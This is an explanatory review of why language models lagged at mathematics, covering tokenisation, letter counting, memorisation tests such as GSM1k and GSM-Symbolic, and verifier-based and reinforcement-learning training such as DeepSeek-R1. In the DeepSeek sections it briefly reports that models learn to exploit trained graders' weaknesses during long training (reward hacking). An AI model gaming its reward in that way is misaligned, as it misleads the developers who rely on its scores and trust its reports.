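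The same lookup for 6 and 9 was active in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used it to compute the year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Swapping in the lookup for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, which is strong evidence that the lookup does the arithmetic, though only for the cases shown. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

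The way numbers are split into tokens can affect how a model calculates as well as how it reads, because it influences which of these internal tools the model develops. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on six-digit additions. With tokens of up to three digits, a model developed representations that track whether a number is even and what its remainder is when divided by 5 or 10, which a last-digit path needs. With most six-digit numbers as single tokens, it did not develop these representations.

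### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In 2024 most chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that a model receives text as chunks, called tokens, rather than as letters. ChatGPT got three when it listed the letters before counting them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, also got three, after about 22 seconds.

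Tokenization is a plausible but incomplete explanation for mistakes in counting letters. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the tokens contain one, zero and two r's, which add up to three. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that, in general, a model that had learned the letters in each token could count exactly by adding in this way. The remaining question is whether models learn those letters and combine the counts.

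Researchers disagree about whether tokenization explains why language models miscount letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) says it does, because a model that doesn't know how many r's are in the token "str" goes wrong at the first step. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested this explanation by giving models words one letter at a time, and the models did not improve. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once, and concluded that the main difficulty was counting.

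The largest of these tests supports a more limited role for tokens, which seem to obscure a letter's position more than its presence. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) drew on 175,000 strings and tested seven models. On average, they counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 89% of the time. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05) and a moderate negative correlation with the true count (−0.31). The models correctly found where a letter first occurs only 44% of the time, and their accuracy on this task fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

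In October 2026, models still had trouble locating text by position. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B in 11 configurations, and none could reliably extract a piece of text given its position in a string. Longer reasoning improved results on some character tasks and worsened them on others.

### Errors that a calculator would not fix

If tokenisation caused the mathematics lag, most of a model's errors should be arithmetical, and a calculator should remove them. Some early failures don't fit this explanation. GPT-3 made a mistake on (1 + 1) × 2, which has no number long enough to split, and GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10 even though it could usually add seven- to nine-digit numbers.

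*Magenta* (2026) provides a more direct check by sorting 14 mathematical errors that a seven-billion-parameter model made on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Three were errors in arithmetic, algebra or counting the members of a set. Four came from unsupported logical steps and four from misreading the problem. Some of the misreadings involved digits, such as copying 17017 as 107017, and the way numbers are split into tokens may have contributed to those. Even if tokens caused every misreading and every calculation error, they would account for only half of the 14 errors. The sample is very small, but testing the token explanation requires this kind of breakdown, and few are available.

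Harder problems produce more errors that a calculator can't correct. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) studied the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model without tools often miscalculated with both three and four numbers, but with four it was much more likely to choose a combination that could not reach the target.

Code has the same limit, because a program can't correct an equation that the model set up wrongly. In the early 2020s, letting a model write a short Python program was a good way to get around its weak arithmetic. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that this advantage has largely gone on grade-school word problems, since current models calculate reliably at that level.

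### Calculation in the models of 2025 and 2026

Longer reasoning has removed much of the remaining weakness. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models, instructed not to use tools, on bare calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. An answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right.

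| Model and reasoning setting | Digits per token | Addition | Multiplication | Tokens written per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | several | 76.6% | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT-5, maximal | several | 98.4% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | one | 82.2% | 20.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | one | 91.0% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro splits numbers into single digits, which should make arithmetic easier if the tokenisation explanation is right. With minimal reasoning, it scored about six points higher than GPT-5 on both operations, a small advantage that may have other causes. With maximal reasoning, GPT-5 gained 84 points on multiplication and scored far higher than Gemini. Writing out the steps mattered much more than the size of the tokens, as the Chicago study would suggest. The researchers could not rule out that the companies' models secretly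 used a calculator, so they treat the scores as upper limits.

Nearly 9,000 tokens is a lot for one multiplication, and reducing that number is now a better reason to change how numbers are tokenized than improving accuracy. Kreitner and colleagues propose a single token for each number, built from its binary digits, and report that small models learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly with it. This is consistent with the finding that whole-number answers are hard to learn, because each number in that experiment had an arbitrary label, whereas these tokens represent the number's binary digits.

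Language models still make errors in long calculations without tools. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on increasingly long additions, and every model's accuracy without code fell well below 100%. Misaligned columns and errors close to a carry accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. Splitting numbers into multi-digit tokens cannot explain Gemini's misaligned columns, because Gemini reads numbers one digit at a time.

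Results on multiplication are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% on products of numbers with up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits and every model failed at 15. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were each asked seven products five times, with factors of up to nine digits, and got all 35 answers right. The longest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which is well known enough that a model may have seen the answer in its training text.

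A model that can run code can avoid most of these difficulties. In *AI-rithmetic*, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually added numbers with a short Python script and did much better than the other models tested, although it still made occasional errors.

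## Grade-school word problems rewritten to test for memorisation

Researchers have rewritten well-known problems, mostly from GSM8K, to test whether models work them out or remember them. The best scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from about 55% in 2021 to more than 95% in 2024.

### GSM8K and the suspicion of contamination

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to test a method in which one model judges another's solutions. They paid people to write roughly 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

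In one sample problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 / 16 = 6.

Models did badly at first. One with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on the others, and only 5.2% when it had to answer without writing out steps. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% with this kind of training. When scores passed 95% less than three years later, many researchers suspected contamination, because training text collected from the internet could have included the questions and their answers.

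A mistake in the answer key shows what contamination could look like. In another of the paper's sample problems, six people share 36 cans of soda. Three drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 cans and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an unexplained 3 to the 22 and gives 11 as the answer. A model that answers 11 has very probably seen the key.

### Five ways to rewrite one problem

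Researchers have rewritten problems in several ways. The table applies each kind of edit to Beth's cookies.

| Edit | Example | Answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problem of similar difficulty | Omar buys 3 boxes, each with 5 packs of 8 pencils, and divides the pencils equally among 10 pupils. How many does each get? | 12 | The model knew the original by heart |
| New names and numbers | Ravi bakes 5 batches of 3 dozen muffins and shares them equally among 20 people. How many does each get? | 9 | The model knew the original by heart |
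| Irrelevant clause | As the original, but 6 of the cookies are slightly smaller than the rest | 6 | The model uses every number it sees |
| Small change that needs a new method | Beth shares her cookies equally among more than 16 people, with none broken or left over. What is the most that each can get? | 4 | The model applies a familiar method without checking that it fits |
| Numbers hidden in a story | As the original, but the problem gives the number of people only by saying that they could form 120 different pairs | 6 | The model cannot turn a description into mathematics |

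When the cookies go to more than 16 people, the solver can no longer divide by 16 and has to find the smallest number above 16 that divides 96, which is 24, so each person gets 4. When the number of people is hidden, the solver first has to solve n(n − 1)/2 = 120 to get n = 16, and then the original solution applies.

Writing new problems or changing the numbers in old ones tests for memorisation, because anyone who can solve the originals should do just as well on the new versions. Adding irrelevant clauses, changing the method required or hiding numbers tests understanding, and a model can fail these tests even if it has never seen the original. Changing the method or hiding numbers also makes a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score on these versions doesn't by itself show a flaw in the model.

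### GSM1k: freshly written problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for memorisation with a set of new problems called GSM1k. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one with a given number of steps, written without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with larger numbers. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems written.

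The two sets seem well matched. Nineteen people tried to spot the new problem among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones may even be slightly easier. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets.

The five models with the largest drops were these.

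| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Command | 44.7% | 38.3% |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |

The frontier models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did better on the new problems. One explanation is that the leading companies kept the test out of their training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. They note that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and they doubt that the company kept the test out of that model's training data alone.

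They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the questions tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of one Mistral model assigned the highest and lowest probabilities of all, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. A developer can also fit a model too closely to a test without training on its questions, for example by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

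### GSM-Symbolic: new numbers and irrelevant clauses

The best-known case for memorisation is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a group working mostly at Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables and adding constraints, such as requiring a whole-number answer. The group filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. In further versions, they added conditions that made the problem longer, or a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

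| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

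Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a goal that is new to the reasoner. They hypothesise that language models instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They argue that changing only the names in a problem would not affect the score of a pupil who understood the mathematics, but it did affect the models' scores, and changing the numbers affected them more. Accuracy also fell faster and faster as they added conditions, which they would not expect of a solver that was simply carrying out more steps.

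Mirzadeh and colleagues' best example of an irrelevant clause is about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that similar sentences in the training data usually called for a subtraction. Showing a group of the stronger models eight solved versions of the same question without the clause did not help.

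The table gives little evidence that the strongest models had memorised the test. With new names and numbers, GPT-4o scored a tenth of a point lower and o1-mini scored higher. The irrelevant clause lowered even o1-preview's score by about 15 points compared with the same templates without it. Memorising GSM8K cannot explain this drop, because the rewritten questions already had new names and numbers before the clause was added.

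### How many of the drops are real

Many of the drops from new names and numbers are small enough to be luck. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors used GSM-Symbolic as a case study in weak statistics. The issue is that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated a model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, when it would have been somewhat different on another 100 questions. For a score p on n questions, the typical error from this source is

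√(p × (1 − p) / n).

Phi-3 mini scored 85% on 100 questions, so the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points. Its score dropped by 4.3 points, and a gap at least that big would arise by chance about one time in four. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions and doubt that more testing would add much.

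By the same formula, chance alone could explain the variation between sets of rewritten questions. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the 50 sets typically differed from their average by 3.0 points, while those of a model with a 79% chance of solving each question would typically differ by 4.1. The remaining evidence for the argument is that Gemma solved some versions of a question but failed others that need exactly the same steps.

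Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 models with downloadable weights, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight of the 20 had a significant drop. They also found that the rewritten questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the ranges to be similar. After they adjusted for this, four of the eight still had a significant drop.

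The causes also differed between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of calculating, which suggests that it struggled with the larger numbers rather than with the reasoning. Only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B seemed to be relying purely on patterns they had learned in training. The other 12 models may also have dropped by a few points, since a loss that small is hard to detect with 100 original questions. The study covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

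Some larger models have small but measurable drops in accuracy. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reworded GSM8K problems and found statistically significant losses of 2.8% for GPT-4.1 and 1.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, while Grok 3's loss of 1.1% was not significant. The losses grew to between 12% and 14% under the strictest filter applied to the reworded problems.

### MATH-Perturb: edits that change the method

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution the same, so a model that has memorised the method will still succeed. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites each of 279 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset in two ways. The original method still solves one version but fails on the other, which changes only a few words. Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote the edits, and a second person checked each answer.

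For example, an original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random and asks for the probability that they sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the edited version, the three give talks in a set order, and the first and second speakers must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second speaker must therefore sit between the other two, which happens in only two of the six possible orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. In at least one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts.

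| Model | Original problems | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath 13B's results are what we would expect if it had memorised problems. It solved 32% of the original problems taken from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set, and this advantage vanished when the numbers in the problems changed. Most other models' accuracy fell little when the edits kept the solution method.

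All the models scored much lower when the method changed, and o1-mini's score fell by 16 points. Part of this drop must come from difficulty, since the new versions often need more advanced mathematics. To separate difficulty from memorisation, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, though these figures are rough because the samples are so small. By memorisation they mean applying a learned technique without checking whether it still fits. The models rarely recited an old solution, and for most of them fewer than 10% of the errors gave the original problem's answer.

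Giving a model the original problem and its solution should help if the model can identify what has changed. The extra material helped nearly all the models on versions that kept the original method. On versions that changed the method, it corrected some answers but made other, previously correct ones wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

### ContextMATH: contest problems told as stories

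*From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the original wording. Its benchmark, ContextMATH, turns problems from MATH and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) into stories. The simpler version turns the variables into things such as the components of an energy system. The harder version also hides some of the numbers in small puzzles, as in the cookie problem with 120 pairs. OpenAI's o1-mini drafted the stories, and three experts checked them.

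On average, the 15 models that Cao and colleagues class as proprietary fell 13 points on the plain stories and 20 points on those with hidden numbers. The 46 open models fell 13 and 34 points, respectively. The table shows some results on the 2025 problems.

| Model | Original AIME 2025 | As a story | Story with hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
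| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 39.6% | 33.8% |

The individual scores are imprecise because each year's exam has only 30 problems and the proprietary models tried each problem once. GPT-5's fall from 90% to 80% is a difference of three problems. The average over many models is more reliable.

Cao and colleagues looked at problems that three of the models had solved in their original form but failed when they were rewritten as stories. About 80% of these failures came from setting up the wrong mathematics, and few came from calculation errors. In one story, a gear could make at most six rotations a minute, and DeepSeek-R1 did not work out that each rotation must take at least 10 seconds.

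Some of the errors may come from flaws in the stories. One original problem counts the sets of three whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187, and asks for the last three digits of the count, which are 735. In the harder version, three drones take a number of steps that must stay "below" a threshold, which the clues fix at 729, although the original allows 729 itself. A model that takes "below" literally gets 422, which would be marked wrong. The three experts may have caught most mistakes of this kind, but this one appears in the paper's printed example.

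Training on stories helped Qwen3-14B solve them. A version that practised on ordinary mathematics problems solved 39.0% of the 2024 stories, while one that practised on a mixture of ordinary problems and stories solved 52.5%, close to its 56.5% on the originals. Models therefore seem able to learn to turn a description into mathematics, although the second version still solved only 38.8% with hidden numbers. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, came out in 2025, so the drops for the best models of late 2026 may be smaller.

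### Problems in less-represented languages

Translation also changes a problem's wording but not its mathematics. For *PLURAMATH*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) had native speakers check translations of 500 problems, from school to olympiad level, into 18 languages that are less common in training data. They tested 27 models and compared the results with those in four widely used languages.

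Scores fell by an average of 2.15 points. The gap was smallest for Greek and Polish, at 0.67 points, and largest for Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, at 4.86 points. GPT-5.4's score hardly depended on the language, at 16.2% in the widely used languages and 15.7% in the others.

These scores are low because the hardest problems count eight times as much as the easiest and the researchers limited each answer to about 2,000 tokens, which cut off many models before they had finished. Most were below 20%, so a gap of two points is usually more than a tenth of the score.

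### Contamination and shallow pattern-matching

People use the word "memorisation" for two claims that have opposite effects on the measured gap between mathematics and other subjects.

Contamination raises scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on a mathematics test, and its training data also gave it the answers to a fifth of them. Its expected score is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68.

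If contamination raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 60% to 68%, and the model scores 75% on an uncontaminated test of general knowledge, mathematics appears to lag by 7 points when the real gap is 15. Contamination of a mathematics test can therefore hide a lag. The gap would look too large only if the general-knowledge test were more contaminated than the mathematics test.

Shallow pattern-matching means a model picks a method because the problem resembles others it has seen, without checking that the method fits. This can happen with problems the model has never seen, and it lowers scores on them. It could make models lag in mathematics, because contest problems often look familiar but need an unfamiliar idea, while a history question may need only the right fact.

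The evidence for contamination is strongest for smaller models, but even their drops on new problems are modest, at 8 points or less on GSM1k. The evidence for shallow pattern-matching covers strong models too, which also did worse when problems included irrelevant clauses or were changed to need a different method. This evidence is harder to interpret, because changing the method makes a problem harder as well as less familiar.

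People might also slip on altered problems. Pupils learn that a school problem usually gives only the numbers they need, so the detail about Oliver's small kiwis might well mislead some of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues assume that pupils who understand the mathematics would not be so easily thrown, but they give no pupils' scores to support this. The people in the GSM1k study did not slip, but their problems were new rather than misleading. If people do make the same mistakes, the models' errors are much weaker evidence that the models cannot reason.

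Memorisation doesn't explain all of the lag in mathematics. If models had only memorised answers, they would have failed nearly all the new problems in GSM1k, but Phi-2 solved half of them despite having one of the largest drops in score. Contamination also can't explain why GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10, because leaked questions would have raised its score.

Shallow pattern-matching fits that failure better, but it may not be specific to mathematics, since GPT-4 also failed most hard programming exercises. GSM1k, GSM-Symbolic, MATH-Perturb and ContextMATH all alter mathematics problems, without a matching set of altered questions on law or history. They show that models could fail when a problem was unfamiliar, but not that this happened more often in mathematics than in other subjects.

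## Reasoning models trained on answers that can be checked

According to the missing-verification explanation, models did badly at mathematics because nothing checked their work. Developers have tested this explanation on a far larger scale than the tokenisation and memorisation explanations, because they could add checks and see whether scores changed.

Cobbe and colleagues gave this explanation in 2021, when a model had no way to correct a mistake once it had written it.

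Arithmetic errors can also ruin a solution, but they can't explain most of the failures in this study. Cobbe and colleagues had trained all their models to use a calculator, and GPT-3 fine-tuned (trained further) on the problems still solved only a little over half as many problems as the system they built next.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Cobbe and colleagues added a second model, called a verifier, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They trained the first model on the GSM8K training problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each. A program labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict the labels. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest.

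Choosing among attempts helps because a model that usually gets a problem wrong will often get it right in a few attempts. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, about five of 100 solutions will be right, and a verifier that can identify them raises the chance of success from 5% to nearly 100%.

OpenAI reported in 2021 that this system scored 55%, close to the children's 60%. A six-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without one, so the verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

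The verifier could also make mistakes. Scores rose as the system chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that searching through more solutions was more likely to turn up a wrong one that the verifier rated highly. The labels were also imperfect, because a solution that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning counted as right.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, addressed answers that were correct by luck by grading each step. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written, mostly to MATH problems, and a grading model learned to predict the labels. To score a whole solution, the model multiplied together its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. A solution whose four steps have estimates of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.20 therefore scores 0.19,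 so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

With this grader choosing among many solutions, the system solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The best model had solved 6.9% of MATH two years earlier. The researchers also tested the system on recent exams that the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. In the table, "most common answer" means the system took whichever answer appeared most often in 100 attempts, without using the grader.

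| Exam | Most common answer | Grader trained on final answers | Grader trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

Grading each step of the model's solutions added 20 points on the AMC contests and between 4 and 9 points on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams. So on many AMC problems, the model had found the right answer, but it was not the one it gave most often. GPT-4's near-chance results on the AMC may therefore have been partly due to unreliability, although those were different contests and the grader had been trained on similar problems.

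Step-by-step grading requires people to label the steps, whereas checking a final answer takes almost no effort. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) acknowledges that nobody knew how well the results would carry over to subjects other than mathematics.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In both of these projects, the model that wrote the solutions learned nothing from the grader. The next idea was to use the checks to train that model. OpenAI announced a model trained this way, o1, in September 2024, but said little about its method beyond calling it large-scale reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

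DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a model that had only been pretrained, without showing it any worked solutions.

1. The system drew 32 questions with known answers.
2. The model wrote 16 complete attempts at each question, reasoning first and then giving a final answer.
3. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests if the question was about programming. It gave a reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format.
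4. The system scored each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question.
5. The system adjusted the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model kept training stable.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

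The score in the fourth step is

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If the reward for format is ignored, a smaller group of 8 attempts, of which 2 are right, has a mean reward of 2/8 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The scores add up to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

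Scoring attempts against each other makes rare successes count for more. If only 1 of the 8 attempts is right, it scores +2.65, but if 7 are right, each scores only +0.38. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, the attempts don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question. With very hard problems, all the attempts are often wrong. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will produce at least one right answer in only about 15% of groups of 16. The method can therefore only reinforce solutions that the model already finds occasionally.

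DeepSeek chose simple rules over a trained grader because it had found that models learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

DeepSeek did not teach R1-Zero how to reason, but its answers grew longer during training, and it began to reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point it began using the word "wait" much more often when it reviewed its work. It had acquired some of the ability to correct itself that Cobbe and colleagues found missing. Allowing longer attempts also seems to have helped, because accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length about four-fifths of the way through training.

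### AIME scores before and after

The standard measure of progress became the AIME contest, which has 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* rates AIME problems between 2 and 6 on a scale where 10 is the hardest problem ever set in a high-school contest.

| Model on AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
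| o1-preview | 44.6% |
| o1 | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek's model before reinforcement learning | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% |
| R1, the version DeepSeek released for general use | 79.8% |

The OpenAI scores come from *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which reports 12% for GPT-4o in its text and 9.3% for single attempts in its table. DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence because it shows one model before and after training. OpenAI hasn't said how o1 and GPT-4o are related, and it let o1 think for as long as its settings allowed.

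Choosing among attempts still helped after reinforcement learning. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it scored 83%. When a trained scorer chose among 1,000 attempts, much as in the 2021 system, the score rose to 93%, or 13.9 questions out of 15, which would place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 100% on the 2025 exam by late 2025.

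### Why mathematics gained so much

o1 also beat GPT-4o in other subjects, but by very different amounts. Raw gains are hard to compare because a model that starts at 88% can gain 12 points at most. The last column of the table gives the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 eliminated. For MATH, for example, the error rate fell from 39.7% to 5.2%, so o1 removed 34.5/39.7, or 87%, of the errors. Correcting for guessing doesn't change this share, because it multiplies both error rates by the same number.

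| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 87% |
| GPQA physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 72% |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
| MathVista | 63.8% | 73.9% | 28% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 23% |
| GPQA biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |

GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions. Physics improved about as much as mathematics, while biology and general knowledge improved much less. MathVista tests mathematics with images, but scores on it improved little, possibly because many of the mistakes come from misreading the image. The gains seem more closely related to how much of a task is calculation and deduction than to its subject. Some of the remaining errors on MMLU may come from faulty questions, which training cannot fix.

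Part of the explanation is that mathematical answers are easy to check. A program can compare two whole numbers, and a random guess at an AIME answer is right only once in a thousand tries, whereas a multiple-choice question with four options would reward a bad argument about a quarter of the time. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, got their best results when they left multiple-choice questions out of the training data.

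Even in mathematics, simple checks don't cover everything. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer, such as a matrix or an equation, matched the correct one. o3 was right in 94% of them. Checking the final answer also doesn't show whether a written proof is valid.

Essays can't be checked in the same way. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotations and trained graders. It ran reinforcement learning on these tasks for only a few hundred steps because longer training led to reward hacking. The results at each stage of R1's development show that the gains closely followed the rewards. AlpacaEval, in the table, estimates how often people would prefer the model's answers.

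| Stage of reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, on problems with checkable answers | 59.0% → 74.0% | 50.1% → 55.8% |
| Second stage, with general requests and trained graders added | 78.1% → 79.8% | 62.1% → 87.6% |

AIME had less room to rise in the second stage, because the model had already received most of its training in mathematics. The small gain on AlpacaEval in the first stage is more informative, because that score had plenty of room to rise. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when people compared answers without knowing which model had written them, strongly preferring o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

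The other part of the explanation is that writing out the steps helps more in mathematics than in most subjects. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered from 110 papers 1,218 comparisons between models that wrote a chain of thought and models that answered at once. On average, the chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as following a program's steps), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised the average from 56.1% to 56.8%.

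Their own tests of 14 models gave similar results. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's answer. Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations rather than planning them, and models did better still when they wrote a plan and passed it to a program that solves equations.

Sprague and colleagues tested ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, so their results don't directly describe o1. But the results help explain why o1 improved so much more in physics than in biology. If a question depends on knowing a fact, a longer chain of thought helps little.

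### Do the gains spread to other subjects?

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether training on mathematics makes models better at everything. If it did, it would narrow every gap, and the lead that mathematics later gained would be harder to explain.

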